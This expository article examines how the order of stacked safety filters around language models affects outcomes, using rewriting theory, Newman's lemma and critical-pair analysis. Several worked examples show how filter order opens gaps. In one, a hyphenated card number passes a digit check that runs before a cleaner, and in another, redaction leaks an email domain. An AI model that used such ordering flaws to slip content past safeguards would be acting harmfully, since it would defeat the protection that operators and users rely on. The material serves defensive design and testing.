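# Order dependence in stacked safety filters for AI systems

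## What does it mean for filters to depend on their order?

Companies that offer a language model to the public usually add several safety filters. One might strip hidden characters from a user's message, the next might mask personal data, and another might refuse the message if it asks for something dangerous. Similar filters process the model's reply before the user sees it. Each filter works on the output of the one before it, so swapping two of them can change the result. This order dependence can be harmless, but some orders let through content that one of the filters was meant to stop.

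A *stack* is a series of safety components that act one after another on the same text, action or model. In a stack that works on text, each component is a *filter*. Stacks are the norm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares four kinds of guardrail tool and concludes that no deployment can rely on just one. According to the same work, the usual production stack starts with a filter that needs little compute and is built from regular expressions (patterns that match strings of characters, such as sixteen digits in a row). Next is a language model that acts as a classifier, followed by validators for business rules and output format.

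### A typical stack

Suppose a customer writes to a support chatbot. A sanitizer first cleans the message, for instance by removing invisible characters or markup. A redactor then replaces names, email addresses and card numbers with placeholders. Next, a classifier accepts or rejects the result. If the classifier accepts it, the language model writes a reply, and output filters mask or block any leaked secrets or harmful content they detect in that reply.

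Real stacks can have filters at more points than this. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, a documentation page for its NeMo Guardrails library, lists five: before the model, on documents that the system retrieves, across the turns of a conversation, around calls to external tools, and after the model. Input and output filters are the most common. *PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, describes routing everything through one proxy, which filters requests on the way in and responses on the way out.

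In some frameworks, components run in the order the developer listed them. LangChain's *Guardrails*, the documentation of a popular toolkit for building AI agents, gives an example with a keyword filter, two email redactors, a human approval step and a final safety check by a model, and explains that they "execute in order". It gives no rule for choosing that order. Some products avoid part of the question by running components in parallel. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a service that evaluates an input against all of its configured policies at the same time.

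The case for stacking filters is that one may catch what another misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that this works to the extent that the filters fail on different inputs, which earlier work on language models recommended relying on but had not measured. They also note that the usual formula for the combined failure rate assumes that both filters receive the same text. In a deployed stack, a filter that alters the prompt changes what the next filter receives, so the result can depend on the order of the filters.

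### Checks, rewriters and guarantees

A *check* is a filter that accepts or rejects its input without changing it, such as a classifier that blocks messages. A *rewriter* is a filter that changes its input, such as a sanitizer or redactor. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway that sits between applications and models, makes nearly the same distinction between "validate" and "mutate" guardrails, but its mutating guardrails can also block. The same detector can serve as either. LangChain's personal-data component, for example, is a rewriter when a developer sets it to redact, mask or hash what it finds, and a check when it is set to "block".

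We can write a filter as a function f that takes a text x and returns either a text or ⊥, which stands for rejection. Running f and then g gives g(f(x)). A rejected text stays rejected, so f(⊥) = ⊥ for every filter f. A check c returns either x itself or ⊥ for any text x.

A filter's *guarantee* is the property it ensures in its own output, such as "contains no email address". Rejecting a text satisfies any guarantee, because nothing gets through. A filter *preserves* a guarantee if text that had the property before the filter still has it afterwards. A guarantee covers only the filter's own output, so whether the property survives to the end of the stack depends on every later filter preserving it.

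Two filters f and g *commute* if applying them in either order gives the same result, g(f(x)) = f(g(x)), for every input x. If the two orders give different results on even one text, the filters do not commute.

A filter is *idempotent* if applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once, so that f(f(x)) = f(x). Any check that always gives the same verdict on the same text is idempotent, but filters that rewrite text often are not. Hooimeijer, Livshits and colleagues, in *Fast and Precise Sanitizer Analysis with BEK*, give the example of a Microsoft function that makes text safe to display on a web page by replacing every character outside a short safe list with a numeric code. It turns `&` into `&#38;`. A second application encodes the punctuation in that code and produces `&#38;&#35;38&#59;`, which a browser displays as `&#38;` instead of the original character. The paper also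 reports that a large web application often applied its sanitizers twice although they were not idempotent.

### The card-number example

Suppose a redactor r replaces the digits of any 16-digit card number with #, and a check c blocks any text containing a 16-digit card number. A customer writes "Please refund card 5105105105105100".

If the check runs first, it finds the card number and rejects the message, so the redactor has nothing to redact and r(c(x)) = ⊥. If the redactor runs first, it produces "Please refund card `################`". The check finds no card number and accepts this, so c(r(x)) is the masked message. The filters do not commute, because the two orders give different results.

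Both outcomes still protect the number, because the model never receives it, and each filter's guarantee holds at the end. The order determines whether the customer gets a refusal or an answer, and either may be right. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* suggests blocking for an application that answers general questions from public documents, and masking for one that summarizes customer-service conversations.

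In either order, the second filter has nothing to do unless the two detectors recognize different card number formats. The check only passes text without card numbers, so a redactor that runs after it has nothing to replace. If the redactor runs first, it removes the numbers the check would have found. An operator who installed both filters as two layers of protection would therefore have only one working layer.

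Order dependence becomes dangerous if we replace the redactor in the example with a cleaner s that deletes hyphens between digits, and the check looks only for sixteen digits in a row. Suppose the customer types 5105-1051-0510-5100. If the cleaner runs first, the check receives the joined digits and rejects the message. If the check runs first, it finds no run of sixteen digits and passes the message. The cleaner then joins the digits, and the model receives the complete card number. The check's result was correct for the text it received, but the cleaner does not preserve the guarantee that the text contains no run of sixteen digits.

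A *safety gap* is an outcome that violates the guarantee of a filter that was in the stack and worked as designed. Requiring that the filter worked as designed excludes ordinary errors. If a classifier misjudges a cleverly worded request, the classifier needs improvement, and the order of the filters may have nothing to do with the error.

If two filters f and g commute, they cannot open a safety gap. Either one could have run last without changing the final result, so that result is an output of both f and g and satisfies both guarantees. However, two filters can fail to commute without opening a gap. The redactor and the check do not commute, yet no gap appears in either order. Order dependence is therefore a reason to look for a gap, but it does not prove that one exists.

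*Interference* is the broader term for one filter changing what another does or undoing what it did. It can occur without any change to the text. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, stacked four defenses for an AI agent's long-term memory by wrapping them around one another. This cut off access to the memory store for one defense, which drops doubtful memories when the agent retrieves them, and it failed on every question. Bhowmik fixed the bug before the reported runs and noted that a silent failure, unlike this crash, could have looked like a valid result.

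### What can differ between two orders

In the card-number example, order changed the *verdict*, meaning whether the stack accepts or rejects. When two filters both rewrite text, their order can change the *text delivered* even if the verdict stays the same. In LangChain, the "mask" setting keeps the last four digits of a card number, and "redact" replaces the whole number with a label. The last four digits reach the model only if the masking filter runs first, because the redactor then no longer finds a valid card number. The result also depends on the detector. The filter that AWS documents can recognize a card number from its last four digits alone, so if it is set to block and runs after a masking filter, it may reject a message that the mask's designer considered acceptable once masked.

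Order can also affect *what is logged*. If the check records every text it judges, the record in the card-number example contains the full number when the check runs first and the masked number when the redactor does. The order that looks stricter to the customer, with the check first, therefore leaves a full card number in a file. According to a secure-coding rule from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, unencrypted card numbers in a log could violate the payment card industry's security standard. Reordering does not always help. In the AWS service, the log of model calls, if enabled, always keeps the original request, whatever the guardrail did to it. The gateway software LiteLLM has a mode with the opposite effect, which masks personal data in the logs but sends the request to the model unmasked. An engineer who investigates an incident from such logs can easily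 be wrong about what text the model received.

The remaining difference is how much computation the stack uses. This may be the only difference of practical interest to the user when every check in the stack judges a text on its own. *Compositional Online Learning for Semantic Data Processing Systems* (Liskowski, Zhao et al., 2026) studies database queries in which a language model answers yes-or-no questions about each row. When a row must pass all the questions, their order changes how many calls the system makes but not the answer, because "A and B" is true exactly when "B and A" is.

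*Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models* (Paranjape, Mandal and Sun, 2026) proves which order has the lowest average cost. Let filter A cost a per item and pass a share p of items, and let filter B cost b and pass a share q. Running A first costs a + pb per item on average, because only the items that pass A go on to B. Running B first costs b + qa. A should therefore go first when its cost per rejection, a/(1 − p), is no greater than B's, b/(1 − q). For any number of filters, swapping neighbors until every pair obeys this rule gives the best order. The filter that costs less per item does not always go first. If A costs 1 unit and rejects 1% of items while B costs 5 and rejects half, starting with A costs 5.95 units on average and starting with B costs 5.50.

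AI companies take advantage of this kind of saving. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a lightweight probe of the model's internal activations that screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. The company puts the extra computation at about 1%, against 23.7% for its previous system, though part of the saving comes from the probe reusing work the model has already done. OpenAI's screen against biological misuse similarly runs a fast topical classifier before a reasoning model, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models. A filter's position relative to the model also affects the bill, since AWS charges for the model's work when a guardrail blocks the response but not when it blocks the prompt.

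The proof by Paranjape and colleagues assumes that each filter's pass rate is fixed and independent of the others. A rewriter breaks that assumption. In the card-number example, moving the redactor to the front raises the check's pass rate to 100%. So an engineer can safely sort independent checks by how much compute they use, but the same sorting may change the verdicts of a stack that also contains rewriters.

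### Where the relevant work comes from

Three older bodies of work are relevant to these questions. Rewriting theory is the mathematics of rules that replace one pattern with another. Its central notion is confluence. *A Critical Pair Enumeration Algorithm for String Diagram Rewriting* (2026) explains that confluence intuitively means that the order of rewrites does not matter. Sanitizer analysis comes from web security, where programs clean untrusted text before a browser displays it. Hooimeijer and colleagues found that only 28.6% of the sanitizers they examined commute, while about 79.1% are idempotent. Compiler research deals with the phase-ordering problem, which arises because a compiler improves a program in a series of passes and each pass changes what the others can do.

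Little of this work concerns AI, and the part that does mostly has other aims. *Reading AI Model Compilation in MLIR Through the Lens of Formal Theories* (2026) applies rewriting theory to the compilers that prepare AI models to run on hardware, not to safety filters. Hu, Park and colleagues observe in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) that research on content moderation classifiers tries to improve the classifier but leaves open where to place it in a pipeline. Their experiments compare filters before the model with filters after it, which tests placement around the model more than the order of the filters themselves.

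*NRT-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate simulated control rooms, fixes the order of its guardrails and explains why, which is rare. It puts a lock against forbidden alarm suppressions after a language-model advisor, so that the lock still applies even if someone overrides the advisor's veto.

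## When does the order of filters make no difference?

Filters that only accept or reject reach the same joint verdict in any order. If a filter rewrites text, order makes no difference only under certain conditions, and the proof for a pair of filters takes a few lines. Rewriting theory has more general theorems, but they describe rules applied repeatedly until nothing is left to change, while most stacks run each filter once.

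### Checks on their own

The order of checks doesn't affect whether a text gets through if each check only accepts or rejects the text, and bases its verdict on that text alone. A check that accepts the text passes it on unchanged, so the next check judges the same text it would have judged if it had run first. The text gets through exactly when every check accepts it, in any order. This applies to the production stack in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, provided that its validators only accept or reject the output and never repair it. The order still determines which check issues the refusal, and therefore which reason the user sees or the log records.

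The checks have to be *stateless*, meaning that earlier messages do not affect the verdict. A rate limiter is not stateless. Suppose it allows 100 messages an hour, and a user sends 100 messages that a classifier blocks, followed by a harmless one. If the limiter runs before the classifier, it has counted 100 messages and refuses the harmless one. If it runs after the classifier, it has counted none and lets the harmless one through.

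A classifier built on a language model may give different verdicts on the same text if the model samples its answers at random. If two such classifiers accept a text with probabilities p and q, independently of each other, the text passes both with probability pq, whichever runs first.

### A check and a rewriter

Write v(x) for the verdict of a check c on a text x, and let r be a rewriter that always returns a text. If c runs first, the pair delivers r(x) when v(x) is "accept" and ⊥ when it is "reject". If r runs first, the pair delivers r(x) when v(r(x)) is "accept" and ⊥ when it is "reject". In both cases r(x) is the only text that can come out, so the two orders agree on x exactly when

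v(x) = v(r(x)).

Rewriting a text with r must not change the verdict. This is always true of texts that r leaves alone, so an engineer only has to consider texts that r changes and that can reach this point in the stack.

Suppose a check rejects messages longer than 4,000 characters, and a redactor replaces each digit of a card number with #. The redactor never changes the message's length, so the order of the two filters makes no difference. If the redactor instead replaces the whole number with the label [CARD], a 4,005-character message containing one 16-digit card number shrinks to 3,995 characters. The check then rejects the message if it runs before the redactor, but accepts it if it runs after.

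The condition can fail in two ways. A rewriter may remove content that the check rejects, as the redactor did in the card-number example. Running the rewriter first then turns a refusal into an acceptance, but the text that gets through has passed the check. Or the rewriter may create content that the check rejects, as the cleaner did when it deleted hyphens between digits. This second failure is the one that creates a safety gap, because running the check first lets through text that it would have rejected.

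### Three or more filters

Two rewriters commute if they change different characters and neither produces anything the other changes. For example, a filter that deletes invisible characters commutes with one that replaces tabs with spaces. A filter that encodes `<` as `&lt;` does not commute with one that encodes `&` as `&amp;`, because the first produces an ampersand. Given the text `<`, encoding `&` first results in `&lt;`, while encoding `<` first results in `&amp;lt;`.

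If every pair of filters in a stack commutes on every text, then all orders of the stack give the same result. Repeatedly swapping adjacent filters can turn any order into any other. The filter that should come first moves to the front one place at a time, then the next one moves into second place, and so on. If y is the text that reaches two adjacent filters f and g, then g(f(y)) = f(g(y)), so swapping them doesn't change the text that the later filters receive. The final result therefore stays the same after every swap. To show that order makes no difference in a stack of five filters, an engineer only needs to check its 10 pairs, rather than compare all 120 orders.

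The words "on every text" matter here. Suppose one filter deletes `<b>`, another deletes `<i>`, and a redactor replaces `secret` with `[X]`. The input is `se<b>cr<i>et`. On this input, every pair agrees:

- The two deleting filters produce `secret` in either order.
- The `<b>` filter and the redactor produce `secr<i>et` in either order, since the redactor finds nothing to replace.
- The `<i>` filter and the redactor produce `se<b>cret` in either order, for the same reason.

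Yet the output of the three filters together depends on their order. If the redactor runs last, the stack delivers `[X]`, and if it runs first, the stack delivers `secret`. The results differ because the `<i>` filter and the redactor do not commute on `secr<i>et`. The user never typed that text; the `<b>` filter produced it. So an engineer can compare pairs of filters on a sample of real messages, find no differences, and still have an order-dependent stack.

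The order of filters makes no difference if every pair commutes, but this condition is not necessary. For example, if one filter rejects everything, every order gives ⊥ regardless of how the others interact. Pairwise commutation is also hard to satisfy, given that few of the web sanitizers Hooimeijer and colleagues examined commute.

### The Church–Rosser theorem

In the 1930s, mathematicians similarly asked whether the order of steps in a calculation affects its result. They were studying Alonzo Church's *lambda calculus*, a notation for functions. In it, λx.M is the function that takes x and returns the expression M. To apply this function to N, we replace x with N throughout M. A long expression can allow this step in several places, and the notation doesn't specify which comes first.

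With ordinary arithmetic added to the notation, (λx. x + x)(2 × 3) is a small example. The result is 12 whichever step we do first. We can multiply first, which gives (λx. x + x)(6) and then 6 + 6, or substitute first, which gives (2 × 3) + (2 × 3) and leaves two multiplications to do.

*Some properties of conversion* (Church and Rosser, 1936) proved that the routes can always meet again. If an expression X₀ reduces to X₁ by one series of steps and to X₂ by another, there is an X₃ to which both X₁ and X₂ reduce. The hard part of the proof, as the example shows, is that substitution can copy unfinished work, so one route may need several steps to catch up with a single step on the other. *Highlights of the History of the Lambda-Calculus* (Rosser, 1984) describes the original proof as long and very complicated.

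Church and Rosser proved the theorem to show that the calculus is consistent. Church and the logician Haskell Curry had built larger logical systems on calculi of this kind, but in 1935 Stephen Kleene and Rosser showed that those systems were inconsistent. It was then unclear how far the underlying calculus could be trusted. Earlier work had shown only that it does not make all functions equal. By the Church–Rosser theorem, if two expressions can be proved equal, both reduce to a common expression. A fully reduced expression can reduce only to itself, so two different fully reduced expressions can never be proved equal unless they differ only in the names of their variables.

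In 1942 the mathematician Max Newman tried to separate the argument from the details of the lambda calculus. According to Rosser, David Schroer discovered that the lambda calculus does not satisfy the hypotheses of Newman's generalization, and later proved a version that does cover it. Another result from Newman's paper has become a standard tool, and it applies more directly to text filters.

### Newman's lemma

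A *rewriting system* is a set of rules such as "replace `secret` by `[X]`", which may apply in any order and at any place until none applies. Write x → y if a single application of a rule turns x into y, and x →* y if some number of applications does, possibly none. A text to which no rule applies is a *normal form*. The lemma concerns three properties, which Amadio (2025), in *Operational methods in semantics*, defines essentially as follows:

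- *Termination*: every sequence x → y → z → … comes to an end.
- *Confluence*: whenever a →* b and a →* c, there is a text d such that b →* d and c →* d.
- *Local confluence*: whenever a → b and a → c, there is a text d such that b →* d and c →* d.

Local confluence requires only that any two texts one step away from a can reach a common text, in any number of steps, while confluence requires this of texts any number of steps away from a.

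In a confluent system, no text has two different normal forms, because the rules would have to lead from both to the same text, and no rule applies to a normal form. If the system also terminates, every text ends in exactly one normal form, regardless of which rule is applied at each step.

Confluence is hard to prove directly because the two routes from a can be arbitrarily long. Newman's lemma removes that difficulty for systems that terminate, which are confluent if they are locally confluent. Klop, in *Term Rewriting Systems from Church-Rosser to Knuth-Bendix and Beyond*, calls Newman's own proof too complicated. The short proof that textbooks now use comes from Huet's *Confluent reductions* (1980).

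Suppose that, in a terminating and locally confluent system, routes from some text could part and never meet. Call such a text faulty. If one or more steps from a faulty text can lead to another faulty text, move there, and repeat. Termination means that this must stop, so there is a faulty text a from which no further faulty text can be reached. Now take any two routes from a, ending at b and c. If either route has no steps, they meet trivially. Otherwise, look at their first steps:

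a → b′ →* b and a → c′ →* c.

1. By local confluence, b′ and c′ both lead to some text d.
2. The text b′ is not faulty, and both b and d are reachable from it. So b and d both lead to some text e.
3. The text c′ is not faulty, and both c and e are reachable from it, the latter by way of d. So c and e both lead to some text f.

Then b leads to f through e, and c leads to f directly. So any two routes from a meet, which contradicts the assumption that a is faulty.

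Arkle and Polonsky (2026) checked the lemma by computer in *A Formalization of Abstract Rewriting in Agda*. Their proof that two routes meet also computes a text where they meet.

### Why termination is needed

Without termination, a system can be locally confluent but not confluent. One example has four texts and the rules b → a, b → c, c → b and c → d. From b, one step leads to a or c, and c can still reach a through b. From c, one step leads to b or d, and b can still reach d through c. The system is therefore locally confluent. But it is not confluent, because b can end at a or d, and no rule applies to either.

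Filters can easily produce this pattern. Let b be `&lt;`, the encoded form of `<`, and let c be `<` itself. One rule decodes b into c, and another encodes c into b. Two redaction rules replace b with `[A]` and c with `[D]`. Encoding or decoding again can repair every disagreement after one step, but the final label depends on which redaction rule acts first.

Klop outlines another proof of the lemma, which explains the role of the loop. A text is "bad" if it can end at two different normal forms. In a locally confluent, terminating system, any bad text would have a single step to another bad text, and so on forever. Termination rules that out, so no text is bad. In the four-text system, b and c are both bad, and the loop allows endless steps between them.

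Termination can also fail without a loop. Amadio gives a system with the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and two final results, a and b. Every number can step to the next one, every even number can also step to a, and every odd number can also step to b. Two different steps from the same number can always lead to the same result, because if one goes to a or b, the other goes to the next number, which can reach that result in two more steps. Yet 0 can end at either a or b.

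The easiest way to prove termination is to find a whole number that gets smaller with every step. If every rule shortens the text, its length is such a number. But many safety filters lengthen text. The rule "replace `&` by `&amp;`" never terminates, because its output contains another ampersand, although a filter that goes through the text once and encodes each original ampersand does finish. Real systems of rules do not always have the properties in the lemma. *Reading AI Model Compilation in MLIR Through the Lens of Formal Theories* explains that MLIR, a toolkit for building compilers, guarantees neither termination nor confluence. The order of its rules may determine the result, and a badly designed set of rules can cycle until an iteration limit stops it.

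Other theorems establish confluence without requiring termination. The Hindley–Rosen lemma states that if two confluent systems commute, the system that combines their rules is also confluent. *A Modular Lean 4 Framework for Confluence and Strong Normalization* (2025) includes machine-checked proofs of this lemma and Newman's lemma. The most versatile method is decreasing diagrams, which attaches an ordered label to each step. Wherever two steps diverge, the paths that rejoin them may use only smaller labels, except for at most one step on each side. *Decreasing Diagrams are Complete for Confluence* (Endrullis, Ivanov and van Raamsdonk, 2026) proves that every confluent system has such a labeling and that three labels are always enough, which settled a question from 1993. The result does not give a program for finding the labels, and for many classes of system no program can decide whether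 confluence holds.

Endrullis and colleagues also give an example in which confluence depends on what counts as one step. Two processes that share a variable compute greatest common divisors by repeatedly comparing two numbers and replacing the larger with their difference. If the comparison and the replacement form a single step, the final result is always the same. If they are separate steps, one process may change the shared variable between the other's comparison and replacement, and the result depends on timing.

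Redactors that run in parallel can fail in the same way. Suppose a digit redactor reads "Ann 1234" and marks characters 5 to 8 for masking, but a name redactor changes the text to "[NAME] 1234" before the digits are masked. If the digit redactor then masks characters 5 to 8 of the new text, it produces "[NAM####234", which leaves three of the four digits readable. If the same two redactors ran one after the other, in either order, they would produce "[NAME] ####".

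### Confluent rules in an order-dependent stack

A stack built from confluent rules can give different results in different orders. One example is a stack with the two rules "delete `<b>`" and "replace `secret` by `[X]`".

Both rules shorten the text, so the system terminates. The patterns `<b>` and `secret` have no characters in common, and neither can overlap with another copy of itself. Any two possible steps therefore act on separate parts of the text, and taking one leaves the other available. This makes the system locally confluent and, by Newman's lemma, confluent, so each text has exactly one normal form. For `se<b>cret` it is `[X]`, because deleting `<b>` gives `secret`, which the other rule then replaces. Rules whose patterns do overlap can produce *critical pairs*, the usual place to look for a failure of local confluence.

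Now turn each rule into a filter that runs once:

| Order | After the first filter | Delivered text |
|---|---|---|
| Strip, then redact | `secret` | `[X]` |
| Redact, then strip | `se<b>cret` | `secret` |

When the redactor runs first, it finds nothing to replace. The stripper then joins the two halves of the word, and the stack stops. Newman's lemma still holds, but it covers rules that are applied until none applies. Here `secret` is not a normal form, because the redaction rule would still turn it into `[X]`. Repeating the whole stack until the text stops changing would fix this case.

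The word "commute" can lead to the same mistake, because rewriting theory uses it in a weaker sense. *Diagram Techniques for Confluence* (Bezem, Klop and van Oostrom, 1998) defines it for rules that may apply any number of times, including zero. Two systems of rules commute if, whenever one takes a to b and the other takes a to c, the second can continue from b and the first from c to some common text. The two rules in the example do commute in this sense. Starting from `se<b>cret`, the deletion rule produces `secret`, and the redaction rule does not apply. The two results can meet at `secret` because the definition lets the redaction rule leave that word alone, even though it could replace it. A redaction filter must replace every `secret` it finds, so the filters do not commute although the rules do. A proof that two sets of rules commute is therefore not evidence that the corresponding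 filters can be swapped.

Filters can also commute when the rule behind them is not confluent. The rule "replace `aba` by `x`" can turn `ababa` into `xba` or `abx`, and it can't be applied to either result. A filter that always works from left to right produces `xba` every time. Two copies of that filter commute, because swapping identical filters changes nothing.

### What safety requires

Two filters that commute cannot create a safety gap, because the output is the same whichever runs last. The same reasoning applies to a stack of any size in which every pair of filters commutes. Safety does not require order independence, though, so a stack can be free of safety gaps even if the order of its filters affects the output.

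A weaker condition also ensures that the final output satisfies every filter's guarantee. Each filter must preserve the guarantees of all the filters before it. The second filter then adds its guarantee to the first filter's, the third adds another to those two, and so on to the end of the stack. If any filter rejects the text, there is no output that could violate a guarantee.

Strip-then-redact meets this condition although the two filters do not commute. The redactor replaces `secret` with `[X]`, and no new `<b>` can form across that label, so the text remains free of `<b>`. The opposite order fails the condition because the stripper can create a new `secret`. Checking for preservation can therefore identify an order that works, since preservation depends on which filter runs second, while commutation is the same for both orders.

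Small details of a filter can decide whether any order works. Suppose the redactor deletes `secret` instead of replacing it with a label. Redact-then-strip still fails on `se<b>cret`, but strip-then-redact now fails too, on `<secretb>`. The stripper finds no `<b>` to remove, and the redactor then deletes `secret` and leaves `<b>`. Neither order is safe if each filter runs once. Replacing `secret` with a label makes strip-then-redact safe again.

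The argument also assumes that each filter's output meets that filter's guarantee. A stripper that searches for `<b>` only once can fail this requirement. Given `<<b>b>`, it deletes the inner `<b>`, and the remaining characters form another `<b>`. To guarantee that its output contains no `<b>`, the stripper has to repeat its search until it finds none.

Checks never change the text, so they preserve every guarantee made by earlier filters. Only a later rewriter can break one. When a check is followed by a rewriter r, its guarantee is preserved if the check would accept r(x) whenever it accepts x. For the two filters to commute, the check must also reject r(x) whenever it rejects x. If only this second condition fails, the stack refuses some messages that it might have accepted after cleaning, which may annoy customers but does not create a safety gap.

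One can often prove from a rewriter's rules that text which passed a check for sixteen digits in a row will still pass after rewriting. A classifier built on a language model guarantees only that it accepts the text it was given, and no one can tell from its parameters whether it will still accept that text after a redactor replaces a name with a label. The practical way to find out is to run the classifier again on the rewritten text.

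None of these conditions ensures that the guarantees are the right ones, so a result that is the same in every order can still be unsafe. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) argues that compliance with a specified rule does not by itself make the wider activity safe, partly because withholding information also has consequences. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot has one filter that deletes `<b>` and another that replaces every digit with #. The two commute, and both guarantees hold in either order. But both orders turn "Take no more than 8 tablets in 24 hours" into "Take no more than # tablets in ## hours", so the patient does not learn the maximum dose.

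## How do overlapping rules reveal a conflict?

By Newman's lemma, a terminating rewriting system is confluent if it is locally confluent. But local confluence must hold for every text in which two rules can apply, and there are infinitely many such texts. *Critical-pair analysis* reduces them to a finite list of short texts in which the patterns of two rules share characters. In a redactor, masking one item at such an overlap can prevent another from being matched.

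### Where two patterns can meet

A rule l → r replaces the pattern l, its *left-hand side*, with r. Suppose a text contains the patterns of two rules, l₁ → r₁ and l₂ → r₂. If the patterns share no characters, the text has the form x l₁ y l₂ z, and applying one rule leaves the other pattern intact. Applying both rules in either order gives x r₁ y r₂ z, so these matches cannot cause a conflict.

Epstein and Sanders, in *Automatic Groups and Knuth-Bendix with Infinitely Many Rules*, distinguish two ways in which the patterns can share characters:

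- *One lies inside the other*, so that l₁ = s l₂ t. The smallest text containing both patterns is l₁ itself. One rule turns it into r₁ and the other into s r₂ t.
- *The end of one is the start of the other*, so that l₁ = s m and l₂ = m t for some nonempty string m. The smallest text containing both is s m t. One rule turns it into r₁ t and the other into s r₂.

In each case the two results form a critical pair. A pattern can overlap with a copy of itself, as `aba` does in `ababa`, so the analysis also has to compare each rule with itself.

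A critical pair *joins* if the rules lead from both results to a common text d. If the overlap occurs inside a longer text, with p before it and q after it, the same steps lead from both results to p d q, because a rule applies wherever its pattern occurs. If a pair does not join, the smallest text containing the overlap is a counterexample to local confluence. A system is therefore locally confluent exactly when all its critical pairs join.

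A program can find the overlaps by sliding one pattern along the other. Patterns of m and n characters have m + n − 1 relative positions in which they share at least one character, and at each position the program only has to test whether the shared characters agree. For rules that terminate, the full procedure is as follows:

1. List every overlap between two left-hand sides, including those of a rule with itself.
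2. Take the smallest text for each overlap and apply each of the two rules to it once.
3. Keep rewriting both results until no rule applies.
4. Compare the two final texts. If they agree for every overlap, the system is confluent. If they differ for even one, that smallest text has two normal forms and the system is not confluent.

When the answer is negative, the engineer also gets a short text that demonstrates the problem and can go straight into a test suite.

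### A name inside an email address

Suppose a redactor for names uses the rule N, and a redactor for email addresses uses the rule E:

- N: `john.smith` → `[N]`
- E: `john.smith@ex.org` → `[E]`

N's pattern lies inside E's, so the smallest text containing both is `john.smith@ex.org`. Applying N gives `[N]@ex.org`, and applying E gives `[E]`. No rule applies to either result, so the pair does not join. There are no other overlaps, because any other would need a second `j` in a pattern, and each pattern has only one, at its start.

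A stack that masks names before email addresses outputs `[N]@ex.org`, because the email redactor no longer finds a complete address. This reveals the domain, which may be enough to tell a reader where the person works. The opposite order gives a better result, `[E]`, which hides the whole address.

The email redactor guarantees that its output does not contain `john.smith@ex.org`, and `[N]@ex.org` satisfies that, so strictly speaking this is not a safety gap. An engineer who tested the stack only against the two guarantees would find nothing wrong. The critical pair is useful here because it shows the two possible outputs side by side, and a person can see that one of them reveals too much.

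### Adding a rule to repair the conflict

*Knuth–Bendix completion*, which Donald Knuth and Peter Bendix published in 1970, repairs a critical pair by adding a rule from one result to the other. In the example, the new rule is

C: `[N]@ex.org` → `[E]`.

The pair now joins, because if N acts first, C then applies and the text still ends as `[E]`. A new rule can create new overlaps, so the procedure has to check C against N, E and itself. It finds none, since C's pattern contains no `j` and only one `[`, and the other patterns contain no `[`. Every rule shortens the text, so the system terminates. Since its only critical pair joins, it is also confluent.

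Epstein and Sanders advise removing redundant rules along the way. E is now redundant because N followed by C turns `john.smith@ex.org` into `[E]` without it. An engineer could therefore replace the email redactor with one that runs after the name redactor and looks for a name label followed by a domain.

A new rule can create an endless loop if its direction is badly chosen. The usual solution is to fix an ordering of all texts in advance and always rewrite the larger text into the smaller one. Epstein and Sanders use an ordering called *shortlex*, in which a shorter text is smaller and alphabetical order breaks ties. `[N]@ex.org` has 10 characters and `[E]` has 3, so the new rule rewrites `[N]@ex.org` to `[E]`, as we wanted.

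Completion with shortlex keeps the safer text only by luck. Suppose the email redactor writes `[EMAIL ADDRESS]`, which has 15 characters. Completion then adds the rule `[EMAIL ADDRESS]` → `[N]@ex.org`, and every masked address turns into the version that leaks the domain. If the redactor uses the same label for ann.lee@firm.com, her address also becomes `[N]@ex.org`, which shows the wrong domain. The completed system is confluent and terminates, but it is worse than before. Counting each label as a single symbol fixes this case, because `[EMAIL ADDRESS]` then has length 1 and `[N]@ex.org` has length 8. In general, the engineer has to choose an ordering in which the safer text is smaller, because completion only makes the results agree.

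The simplest form of this problem is a partial overlap, as between the rules `ab` → `X` and `bc` → `Y`, where the end of `ab` is the start of `bc`. The smallest text containing both patterns is `abc`, which becomes `Xc` if the first rule is applied first and `aY` if the second is. Neither result can change further. If `a`, `b` and `c` stand for pieces of personal data, the first result leaves `c` readable and the second leaves `a` readable. Completion would add a rule that rewrites one result to the other, which makes the outcome predictable but still leaves `a` or `c` exposed.

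A better repair is to add the rule `abc` → `Z`, which specifies the result for the whole overlap. This creates two more critical pairs, `Z` with `Xc` and `Z` with `aY`. Completion resolves them by adding the rules `Xc` → `Z` and `aY` → `Z`, so every route from `abc` ends at `Z`.

Completion may also go on forever. One rule is enough to cause this:

`aba` → `ab`

The rule overlaps with itself in `ababa`. Applying it at the start gives `abba`. Applying it at the end gives `abab`, which the rule then turns into `abb`. So completion adds `abba` → `abb`. The new rule overlaps with the original in `ababba`, which leads to `abbba` → `abbb`, and so on with one more `b` each time. Epstein and Sanders write that the process usually does not terminate in their field, the study of infinite groups. The infinite list of rules can still be useful if it has an obvious pattern, as *Twisted right-angled Artin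 groups* (2024) reports for its own examples. The pattern here is to delete any `a` that follows an `a` and one or more `b`s.

### What a program can decide

A finite system has finitely many left-hand sides and so finitely many overlaps. If it also terminates, each of the four steps above finishes, so a program can decide whether the system is confluent. For string rules that always shorten the text, the check takes polynomial time, according to the survey of known results in *Undecidability of Confluence for Binary Length-Reducing Cycle Rewriting* (2026). The rules of a redactor with a fixed list of words and names always shorten the text if we count each label as one symbol and every listed word has at least two characters.

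No program can decide termination for every set of string rules. Such rules can simulate any computer program, so a general test for termination would determine whether an arbitrary program halts. Alan Turing proved that impossible. *String Rewriting Systems* (2026), an introduction to the field, lists termination as an open problem even for systems with a single rule. Confluence is also undecidable in general.

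Decidability also depends on strings having two ends. The 2026 paper on cycle rewriting studies rules applied to characters arranged in a circle, and proves that confluence is then undecidable, even with only two different characters and rules that always shorten the text. On a line, the smallest text in which two rules overlap is a complete text, so if its two results can't be joined, the rules are not confluent. This test fails on a circle because other characters always close the loop, and they may help the two results meet. A program can still eventually find a counterexample if one exists, but no program can confirm confluence in every case where it holds.

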